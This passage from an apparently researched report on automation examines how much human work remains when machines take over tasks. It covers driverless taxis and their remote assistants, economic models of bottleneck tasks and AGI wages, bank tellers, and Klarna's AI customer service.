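The radiologist headcount would be one of the last numbers to fall, because doctors train for years and then work for decades. Vacancies should fall earlier. If employers advertised fewer jobs and filled them faster while caseloads kept rising, software would probably be doing some of the work. Falling caseloads would instead suggest that demand had dropped, as it did for checks. Hospitals might next offer fewer training places. A drop in applicants would be harder to interpret, because talk of AI may put medical students off a profession that still needs them, as the radiologist Tonie Reincke fears.

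A decline may appear in European screening before it appears in any national statistic. The figure to watch is the number of human readings per woman screened, which was two under the old system and about 1.1 in MASAI. If it falls below one in ordinary practice, software will be closing cases alone, and screening programs could use the time saved to screen more women, or they could hire fewer radiologists. In the United States, a falling fee for reading screening mammograms would be an early sign of decline, and a Medicare decision to pay for scans that no physician has read would matter more than any new product. The European Union's human oversight requirement for AI in medical devices is due to apply from August 2028, and regulators will have to decide whether a monitoring system like Vara's satisfies it.

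## Driving

Because of payment and insurance rules, a doctor still reads almost every American scan, but several states now let cars carry passengers without a driver. Driving therefore shows more clearly than radiology how much work exceptions create when no person has to check everything the machine does.

In 2002 Autor and colleagues named three tasks that almost anyone can do but that computers were unlikely to take over "any time soon": mopping floors, removing staples and "maneuvering a vehicle through traffic". Driving takes eyesight and fine control of movement, and scientists understood both too poorly to describe them in a program. In 2004 two of those colleagues, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, argued in their book *The New Division of Labor* that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic responds to so many things that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the full set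 of rules.

### The left turn

Part of making a left turn is calculating whether there is time to cross before an oncoming car arrives, and machines do this better than people. A car 120 meters away traveling at 15 meters a second, about 34 miles an hour, arrives in eight seconds, which is enough time for a turn that takes six. Electronic Design's *No left turn for autonomous vehicles?* quotes the writer Tom Vanderbilt as saying that people can judge an approaching car's speed only when it is very close.

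The arithmetic of a left turn fails if the oncoming driver speeds up to beat a yellow light or slows down to let the turning car through, or if a pedestrian steps into the street it is about to enter. Experienced drivers pick up hints that these things are about to happen, such as a slight drop in speed or a turned head, but they can't list the hints or say how they weigh them. A programmer would need a rule for each hint and for every combination. The example was strong in 2004 and for years afterward. In 2017 Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, expected self-driving cars to need another five to ten years to turn left safely, according to Eponymous Pickle's *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017). He thought the hardest cases required predicting what other people were thinking.

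Engineers worked around the missing rules in much the same way as translation researchers. A test car records everything around it, so the recording also shows what people did next, such as whether an oncoming driver yielded. Engineers train a neural network on many such recordings until it can estimate where each car and pedestrian will probably go, and the planning software picks a path that avoids them. Nobody has to explain how one driver can tell that another will yield. Levy (2021), not the Levy of the 2004 book, wrote in a draft on robot trucks that it now matters less whether a task is clearly definable.

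Another solution, similar to AT&T's lettered dial, would have been for cars to broadcast their position and speed to each other by radio, which would have left the software less to infer. The US road safety regulator proposed requiring such radios in 2016 but never finished the rule. AT&T could redesign dialing because it owned the network, but taxi companies don't own the roads, so their cars have to handle them as they are.

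### From desert races to taxis without drivers

In March 2004, the year the book came out, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a 142-mile desert course, and the best one got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's won. Its laser scanners could assess the ground only a short way ahead, so its software learned how that ground looked in camera images and looked for similar ground farther ahead, without anyone having to define a road. In 2007 DARPA moved the race to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic law among human drivers, and six of the 11 finalists finished.

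John Leonard, who led MIT's team in that race, still counted left turns in heavy traffic and police officers directing cars by hand among the hard problems. Driverless Future's *The left turn problem for self-driving cars has surprising implications* proposed a simple solution for the police officers' signals, in which the car could send its camera pictures to a control center and a person there would tell it what to do.

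In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a trained driver at the wheel and an engineer in the next seat. Testing this way saves no labor, and it gives the driver the watching job that Bainbridge called impossible. Companies still use safety drivers to test new software and new places. Holders of California testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) accompanies a list of the times a safety driver took over.

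Google's project became Waymo, which opened a taxi service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 with only passengers in the car. By October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 cars and sold more than half a million rides a week (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Stumpf counts 15 cities, Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counts 14, and Waymo lists 13 operating areas, presumably because some areas contain more than one city. Tesla has run a much smaller service in Austin since June 2025. In September 2026 it began offering rides in cars without steering wheels, and federal regulators opened an investigation the next day (ABC News, 2026, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*).

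The 2002 forecast was right about the timing, since eighteen years passed before the public could hail a driverless car. The reasoning behind it was much weaker, because engineers built such cars without ever discovering the rules of the left turn.

### The safety record

Waymo says that over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo estimates the human figure from police-reported crashes and the number of miles people drive in the areas where it operates.

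Flaws in the comparison can't easily explain a gap this wide, but the comparison has limits. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted, or driving old cars without modern brakes, so a sober taxi driver in a new car would be a harder standard. About 1.25 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's distance, which is too few to measure a difference in deaths alone. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and cars keep changing, so the older miles may not show how the current cars perform. He also thinks self-driving cars need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand.

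The crash figures also come from cars that could call on people for help. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and remote assistant need to be safe in combination. The figures are good evidence about that combination, but they don't show how the cars would do alone.

### What remote assistants can do

Remote assistance is advice that staff elsewhere give a driverless car when its software has low confidence in what to do. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent seven companies 14 questions about it and published their answers.

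*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote assistant's job at the truck company Aurora to that of a dispatcher who tells a truck driver about an unusual road closure. The assistant can make suggestions, but only the truck's software steers and brakes. If nobody answers, the truck pulls off the freeway by itself. At the robotaxi company Motional, the car stops and proposes a plan, which an assistant approves or replaces with another path.

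Waymo's reply to Markey describes the same division of labor on a larger scale. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of assistants, but it keeps working on the answer itself and usually finds it before they do. The assistants do not watch the cars. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how to get past an obstacle. The software can reject the advice. In one case Waymo describes, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. A senior team in the United States deals with crashes, the police and towing. Its members can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 nobody had done this outside training.

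As a last resort, Tesla's remote assistants can take over the steering and drive at up to 10 miles an hour, so they can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the police.

### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo called the number a trade secret and "not material" to judging its software.

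Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, a figure collected by the state's taxi regulator. That is about one stop every 200 miles and 4 for every 100 rides, close to the 3 percent of checks sent upstairs at Cabot Bank. The total number of questions to assistants must be higher, because the count covers only stops and an assistant can answer some questions while the car is moving.

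Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially over time and would keep falling. In California, the rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Two quarters are too few to show that progress has ended, especially since cars returned to the freeways in the third quarter, but they don't support the claim of rapid improvement.

Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles, but only about 6 percent were by 2026. If other kinds of request stayed as common as before, there would now be about 11 requests for every 100 in 2022. This is only an inference, because Motional did not give the total. The company also uses paths that a person has reviewed as training data, which is "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time".

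### Staff per ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, published in February 2026, reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. The company's 3,000 cars gave more than 400,000 rides and drove more than 4 million miles a week.

Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. The table compares this with the drivers Waymo would have needed for the same miles, assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour. City traffic is often slower, and slower speeds would require more drivers.

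| | Remote assistants | Drivers for the same miles |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 11,760 | 200,000 |
| Full-time jobs at 40 hours | about 290 | 5,000 |
| Minutes of work per ride | 1.8 | 30 |

Each ride used about one-seventeenth as much labor as a ride with a driver. At 20 miles an hour, only about 1,200 of the 3,000 cars would have been moving at any moment, or about 17 for each of the 70 assistants. The often-quoted ratio of 43 cars per assistant is higher because it includes the whole fleet, which spent much of the week parked or charging.

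Even this many assistants seems to be more than the stops require. At California's rate, 4 million miles would produce about 19,600 stops a week, which leaves 36 minutes of staff time for each. Waymo says an exchange usually lasts seconds, so the assistants must spend most of their time on questions that do not stop a car, on crashes and other long cases, or on waiting.

Assistants are a small minority of the people who keep driverless taxis running. Waymo told Markey that it was creating "thousands of jobs" for mechanics, test drivers and operations staff, and listed electricians, security guards and the people who get cars ready for passengers. If that means 3,000 jobs, the service employs about 3,300 people to provide rides that would take 5,000 drivers, a much smaller saving than the table suggests. This comparison somewhat understates the saving, because cars with drivers also need mechanics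 and some of the jobs come from building depots and testing in new cities. But taxi drivers also do their own cleaning and refuelling. People still clean and charge driverless taxis because these tasks are awkward for a machine, though they require little judgment.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. According to a filing to the state's taxi regulator (Waymo 2026), Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

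Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though ordinary congestion caused some of these. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, about 60 at most, people had to fetch the car. Police officers or firefighters moved two cars by hand.

The staffing formula uses averages, so it works well only if exceptions arrive separately. Suppose 400 cars are on the road in a blackout, each meets ten dark traffic lights an hour and requests help at every one, and each answer takes a minute. Answering those 4,000 requests an hour would take 67 people working without a break, nearly as many as Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. On a normal evening, the same 400 cars would send so few requests that a handful of people could answer them.

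Bainbridge's solution of shutting down where stopping does little harm does not work in an intersection, because a stopped car blocks the cars behind it, and perhaps an ambulance. A robotaxi company therefore needs either spare staff or fewer requests for help, and Waymo mainly chose to reduce requests. It added an alarm for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Exceptions that arrive together usually have the same cause, so one person can sometimes resolve them for hundreds of cars.

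Waymo keeps some people for emergencies, including a round-the-clock team of incident managers and more than 100 specialists it can call on. A company needs such a team whether it has 1,000 cars or 20,000, so the team's cost per ride falls as the fleet grows.

### Mistakes the software did not notice

A remote assistant can help only if the car's software sends a request. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions.

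According to Sataua, similar incidents had led Waymo to stop freeway rides in May, and it changed its software before resuming them in late July. The changes did not solve the problem. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that after the November ban Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. Its cars still use freeways for tests, but with a specialist at the wheel, so exceptions have brought back the driver, though only for testing.

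These errors resemble the fluent mistranslations that worried Bar-Hillel, because nothing marks them as doubtful. Asking a person for help doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Federal regulators are now examining whether a later software fix worked, because reports of cars passing stopped school buses continued. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 cars, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

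### What the law requires

No federal standard governs remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate the companies' practices, and his office announced a bill that would regulate where assistants work, their qualifications, the speed of their connection and what the companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses, which Markey considers a safety risk. Waymo replies that these assistants learn local road rules and never handle the most complex cases.

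Since July 1, 2026, California has required driverless car companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency officials and every driverless car to have a voice link to a remote human operator, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The aim is to let a firefighter talk to a person when a car is in the way. A member of Congress has also proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

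Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, according to a commentary that Human Progress (2026) quotes. Under that rule, Waymo's 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. China has since relaxed the rule. A government can evidently require companies to employ people for exceptions, but the requirement lasts only as long as the government accepts higher fares.

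### What is left of the driver's job

Driving supports the claim that automation still needs some people. Every company that answered Senator Markey's questions uses remote staff, and Koopman points out that the industry has repeatedly expected to do without them and been wrong. People also have to retrieve stranded cars. Police may find it harder to help with Teslas that have no steering wheel, because they can't steer them.

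The claim that automated cars need many people is wrong if "many" means compared with the number of drivers, but it could still look right for a while. Stumpf reports that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. With one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, it would need about 465 on duty and nearly 2,000 full-time assistants, seven times as many as in February 2026. Visitors to the remote assistance center would see rapid hiring, as visitors to the Salt Lake City keyers did. But the 20,000 cars would drive as many miles as about 33,000 full-time drivers.

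Most taxi drivers still have work because Waymo has not yet built enough cars or reached enough cities to replace them. Its half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, roughly one-eighteenth of the daily Uber pickups implied by the figures in *Ghost Work*. Remote assistance has not protected the drivers' jobs.

It is hard to judge whether the remaining jobs are better, because none of Markey's questions was about pay. Aurora's assistants are employees with bonuses and shares, and some used to drive its test trucks, but they work 12-hour shifts. Waymo scores its assistants on accuracy and speed, as the Postal Service scores its keyers, and takes an assistant off live work immediately after a mistake. It hires its assistants in the Philippines through contractors. Pictures of a blocked street can be sent abroad as easily as images of checks, whereas a taxi driver has to work in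 the passenger's city.

Driverless cars have served the public for only six years, so it is too early to say how long remote assistants will remain. Their answers help train the software to manage without them, although the unchanged rate in California suggests that new streets and situations can raise new questions as old ones are resolved. California's required voice link will keep at least one person on the line for as long as the law stands, but the law sets no limit on how many cars that person may handle.

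## What economic models say about the work left to people

Waymo's remote assistants do about one-seventeenth as much work as drivers would, but without them some of its cars would stay stuck. A small amount of work can be worth a lot if the rest of the job depends on it. Economists have modeled when automating most of a job makes the remaining work more valuable and when that value disappears.

### Tasks that multiply

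The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modeled work in which a mistake in any task can ruin the product. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of making the product worthless. Leaving equipment aside, a product that takes three tasks has the expected value

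output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃

A firm cannot make up for low quality with numbers, since two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

Suppose a restaurant meal depends on buying the ingredients, cooking them and serving the food, and people do each task at a quality of 0.8. The meal then keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of its full value. If machines take over the buying and serving at a quality of 0.99, the meal keeps 78 percent. A better cook is now worth more to the restaurant. Raising the cook's quality from 0.8 to 0.9 used to add 6.4 percentage points and now adds 9.8, because mistakes in buying and serving spoil fewer well-cooked meals.

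Kremer used the model to explain differences in pay between firms and countries. Autor applied it to automation in 2015, arguing that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes his argument.

This is a better reason than the exceptions argument to expect valuable work for people, but it concerns tasks rather than cases. Every meal needs all three tasks, whereas an exception is one case among many. If machines can't read one letter in 100, the other 99 are unaffected, so a keyer's work doesn't become more valuable as machines get better at reading the rest. Kremer's model fits remote assistance better, because a taxi company that could not rescue its stuck cars would have trouble selling any rides.

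### More time for fewer tasks

In Kremer's model, each worker does one task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model one worker with several tasks and a fixed number of hours. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

In an invented example, a worker has six hours for three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends two hours on each task, output is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a machine does one task with a quality of 2, the worker can spend three hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Even if the machine's quality were only 1, output would be 9, still more than the worker produces alone. If machines do two tasks with a quality of 2, the worker can spend all six hours on the third, and output is 2 × 2 ×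 6 = 24.

The firm could also let a machine do the last task and dismiss the worker. The table shows what the firm would lose, ignoring the cost of the machines.

| Quality of the machines | Output with the worker on the last task | Output with machines alone | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

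The worker's contribution doubles as the machines improve from 2 to 4, then falls to zero, even though the worker's ability stays the same. Someone who saw only the first three rows would expect it to keep rising. Centaur chess followed much the same pattern.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. This criticism is fair as long as the worker keeps a task. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans cautions that workers' pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because their contribution may be rising while the firm's alternative to employing them also improves.

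Firms also have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the firm still needs the worker for 19 other tasks, it keeps paying the wage, but if this is the only task left, it saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader replied that, under the model, white-collar workers would become more and more valuable until they suddenly lost their value.

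### Why bottleneck tasks earn more

Multiplying qualities is only one way to describe tasks that depend on each other. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a more general formula for total output Y, where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines do:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The constant σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, the tasks are complements, and even an infinite amount of one cannot replace another. For three tasks and a σ of one half, the formula becomes

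1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃

If people do 3 units of each of three tasks, output is 1. If machines take over two of the tasks and do ten times as much, 30 units of each, output rises to only 2.5. If they do a hundred times as much, output is 2.94. It can never pass 3, the number of units people still do of the remaining task, which is called a bottleneck task.

Most of the income also goes to the people doing the bottleneck task. In a competitive market with a σ of one half, a task's share of income is Y/Yᵢ, so the human task's share rises from 33 percent to 83 percent in the first step and 98 percent in the second. After the first step, the people doing it earn more than six times as much as before, although output has grown only two and a half times.

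People who did the other two tasks need to move to the third to benefit. If they all do, the third task gets 9 units of labor instead of 3, and each worker earns about 3.5 times the original wage. Everyone still gains, but the task pays less because it is less scarce. This assumes that anyone can do the remaining task. If it takes rare expertise, only a few people collect the gain, as Autor and Thompson's example of accounting clerks suggests.

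Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, 87 percent of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have helped little because the tasks they hadn't automated would have held back output. The estimate is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year.

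### When customers buy enough

A worker whose remaining task has become more valuable may still lose the job, because each worker now produces more. As with exceptions staff, the number of jobs grows only if sales rise by a larger factor than labor per unit falls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans takes this to mean that workers could spend the whole day on the remaining tenth. Each worker would then serve ten times as many customers, so employment would fall unless customers bought ten times as much.

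Lower prices may bring in some of those customers. Imas gives the usual rule that employment grows if demand is elastic, meaning that sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls. When wages are only part of the cost, demand must be more elastic than that for employment to grow. If labor is half the price of a service and automation removes 90 percent of the labor, the price falls by at most 45 percent, but sales must grow tenfold to keep employment the same. A better service might also attract more customers, as Gans points out.

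The economist James Bessen argues in *Automation and Jobs* (2017) that demand usually responds strongly to falling prices at first and weakly later. In two centuries of American textile, steel and car making, he found that productivity and employment grew together for decades. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further productivity gains cut jobs. American broadwoven textile mills had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for part of the loss. A strong response in demand also explains why the number of radiologists has risen along with their caseloads, and why the number of translators could grow while machines took work from them.

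### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bessen's best-known example is the bank teller. The first American cash machine opened in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). *Automated Teller Machine*, a case study from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010.

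According to Bessen's explanation in ATM Marketplace, ATMs took over cash withdrawals and many deposits, which cut the number of tellers needed at a branch in the average urban market from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competed for customers by increasing the number of urban branches by 43 percent.

These figures don't quite meet the condition for job growth. If a branch needed 13 tellers instead of 20, banks had to open 54 percent more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The number of urban branches rose by 43 percent, which would have left them with about 7 percent fewer tellers in total. The new branches therefore help explain why teller jobs did not collapse, but the growth in those jobs must have come mostly from other years or places.

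In June 2011, President Obama used cash machines as an example of technology displacing workers, and people have often cited the teller figures against him. He was wrong about the previous four decades, but teller employment was already falling when he spoke. BLS counted 526,750 tellers in 2002 and 607,960 in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*). By May 2011 the number had fallen by a tenth, to 544,150 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*). BLS's *Tellers* lists 339,200 for 2025, 44 percent below the 2007 figure. BLS expects a further fall of 13 percent over ten years, according to Data USA's *Tellers*.

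*Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) attributes the loss of teller jobs to mobile banking. An occupational outlook on CareerPlanner also says that new branches had created the jobs and that online and mobile banking then reduced the number of branches. Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch for others until phones removed most reasons to come. The tellers' remaining tasks were a bottleneck only while banking took place in branches, much as Cabot's exceptions clerks depended on customers writing checks.

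Tellers' median pay rose from $11.02 an hour in 2007 to $20.69 in 2025, an increase of roughly a fifth after inflation. Their real pay fell slightly between 2002 and 2011, when there were far more tellers. The remaining work may have become more valuable, but pay also rose in many low-wage jobs after 2020.

### When machines can do the bottleneck task

Machines may eventually be able to do every task, and three papers model what would happen to wages if they could: *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) and *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people can do. The table compares the three papers' assumptions with those of the earlier models.

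| Model | Key assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Gans and Goldfarb | The qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, and the worker keeps some of them | They can rise as machines take over the other tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | Tasks are complements, and machines improve much faster than people | They can rise while human tasks limit output |
| Korinek and Suh | Machines take over tasks in order of complexity, which may or may not have an upper limit | They can rise forever if enough hard tasks remain, and collapse if machines can do them all |
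| Restrepo | Machines can eventually do all work, and computing power grows without limit | They settle at or below the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker |
| Farboodi and colleagues | Data improve machines at the tasks they do and let them take on new ones | They stop growing in the long run if tasks are strong enough complements |

Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs to do it. As computing gets cheaper, machines take over more complex tasks. The invented figures below apply their model to an economy whose machines can do nine times as much work as its people. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one half, and both output and wages start at 1.

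| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines make the human tasks scarce, then fall because people crowd into fewer tasks. When 90 percent of tasks are automated, there are just enough people to do the last tenth as fast as machines do the rest. Beyond that, some people have to do work that machines also do, for what it would cost to use a machine, and competition lowers everyone's pay to that level.

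In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall to their lowest level while a tenth of all tasks are still beyond any machine. This is the most damaging result for the exceptions argument, because some people would still be needed but their work would pay no better than before automation. Building more machines would raise wages, because human work complements machine work and would become scarce again relative to it. With 19 times as much machine work as human work, wages would not reach their lowest level until machines could do 95 percent of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the building of machines.

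Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks always remain for people and wages rise forever. In the second and third, machines can do everything within 20 years and within five years, and wages collapse. Those two timelines come from the range Hinton gave for AGI in 2023. In the fourth, AI quickly automates much cognitive work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks, and wages collapse, then recover as the stock of machines catches up. Korinek and Suh add that society could reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people even when machines could do them, and that enough of these jobs might keep wages growing.

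*Data-Driven Automation* models machines that get better at their tasks, which raises wages, and take over new ones, which lowers them. When tasks are strong complements, the two effects cancel exactly in the long run, so wages stop growing while output grows explosively. When tasks can replace one another easily enough, automation can remain incomplete while wages keep growing.

Jones and Tonetti expect the bottlenecks to last longer. If AI continues the historical pattern, their simulated growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. Because both simulations extend past rates of automation, they are weak evidence about how fast AI will advance, but better evidence that the last few tasks can delay the gains for decades.

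Restrepo's model describes what happens when no such tasks are left. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, which it can do without. Machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, perhaps alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. But if the computing power to do an hour of someone's work costs $30, no employer will pay that person more than $30 an hour. People may keep supplementary work because their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

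In Restrepo's model, total output keeps growing with computing power but wages do not, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day do 10⁵⁴. He puts current capacity at 10²¹, which would match at most 100,000 brains. The model's long run would therefore be very distant if computers needed as much computation as brains for the same job, but they often need far less, as when a pocket calculator does a bookkeeper's sums.

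### Work for people who are worse at everything

The exceptions argument fails once machines can handle the exceptions. The argument from comparative advantage, which Simon made in 1960, holds even if machines are better than people at every task, as long as machine time is limited. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, cite the common comparison in which AGI is to people as people are to ants. Even ants might be worth trading with, because the stronger party has other uses for its time.

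Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or answer 10 calls in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or answer one call. The AI could draft ten contracts in the time it takes to answer a call, while the person could draft only one, so the person should answer the calls even though the AI is ten times faster at them.

The main objection is that this guarantees people work but not a decent wage. An hour of the person's calls saves six minutes of the AI's time. If the AI costs $100 an hour, the person's work is worth at most $10 an hour. If the AI's cost falls to $10, the person's work is worth at most $1, even though the person has the same comparative advantage in answering calls. Restrepo adds that comparative advantage doesn't even guarantee people a separate set of tasks. The AI economy would be like a very large country trading with a small one, where the large country may make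 both goods and set their prices.

Restrepo argues that AGI cannot lower competitive wages on average, because a group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without it and produce what they produced before. He concedes that this argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and people own these resources as well as their labor. But workers who own no land would have to pay higher rents without gaining from its rising price.

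Handing work back and forth between people and AI also takes time and effort. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model AI systems that carry out several steps in a row, and show that assigning steps by comparative advantage can then fail. If a person is relatively good at the third of five steps, giving them that step means stopping the AI after the second, explaining the state of the work and passing the result back. The firm may do better to let the AI do all five, even if it does the third poorly.

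## Current claims that people will handle what AI cannot

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step jobs with little supervision. Agents now do parts of office work that no earlier machine did. People who expect to keep working alongside them usually have one of three roles in mind: taking the cases an agent cannot finish, supplying judgment on open-ended work, or checking and approving what the agent does.

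MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Machines Can't Do (Yet) in Real Work Settings*, which draws on Thomas Davenport and Steven Miller's 2022 book of 30 workplace case studies, gives examples of people handling what AI cannot. A helper walked behind a robotic weeder in a lettuce field to watch for problems. A manager at the Singaporean bank DBS said "there will always be a subjective element" in deciding which transactions are suspicious. Doctors made the final diagnosis after software proposed one. Davenport and Miller concluded that "human fixers will have long-term employment".

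They acknowledged that a reader in 2032 might find their list of AI's limits quaint, but parts of it became outdated sooner. They thought software could not judge the tone of a text, or make use of a clothing customer's note that her husband was coming home from a posting overseas. Current language models do both easily. The physical tasks on the list have held up better, since someone still has to set up the equipment that tests a locomotive's oil.

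All three claims have defenders today. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish payments company Klarna, promises customers that they can always reach a person. Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of MIT include judgment and creativity among the abilities that AI cannot easily copy, according to a blog summary of their work, *EPOCH SCORE* (2025). Axios' *AI's taste test* (2026) reports that some AI optimists and some critics think nobody can teach a machine taste. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

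### Klarna's customer service

The buy-now-pay-later company Klarna stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023 so that AI could replace some labor, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Early in 2024 it gave customers an assistant built on OpenAI's models, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of all chats (Sacra, *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*). Klarna said this was the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to the year's profit. Klarna's own workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because it did not replace people who left, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000, according to Finextra's *Klarna rethinks AI customer service push*.

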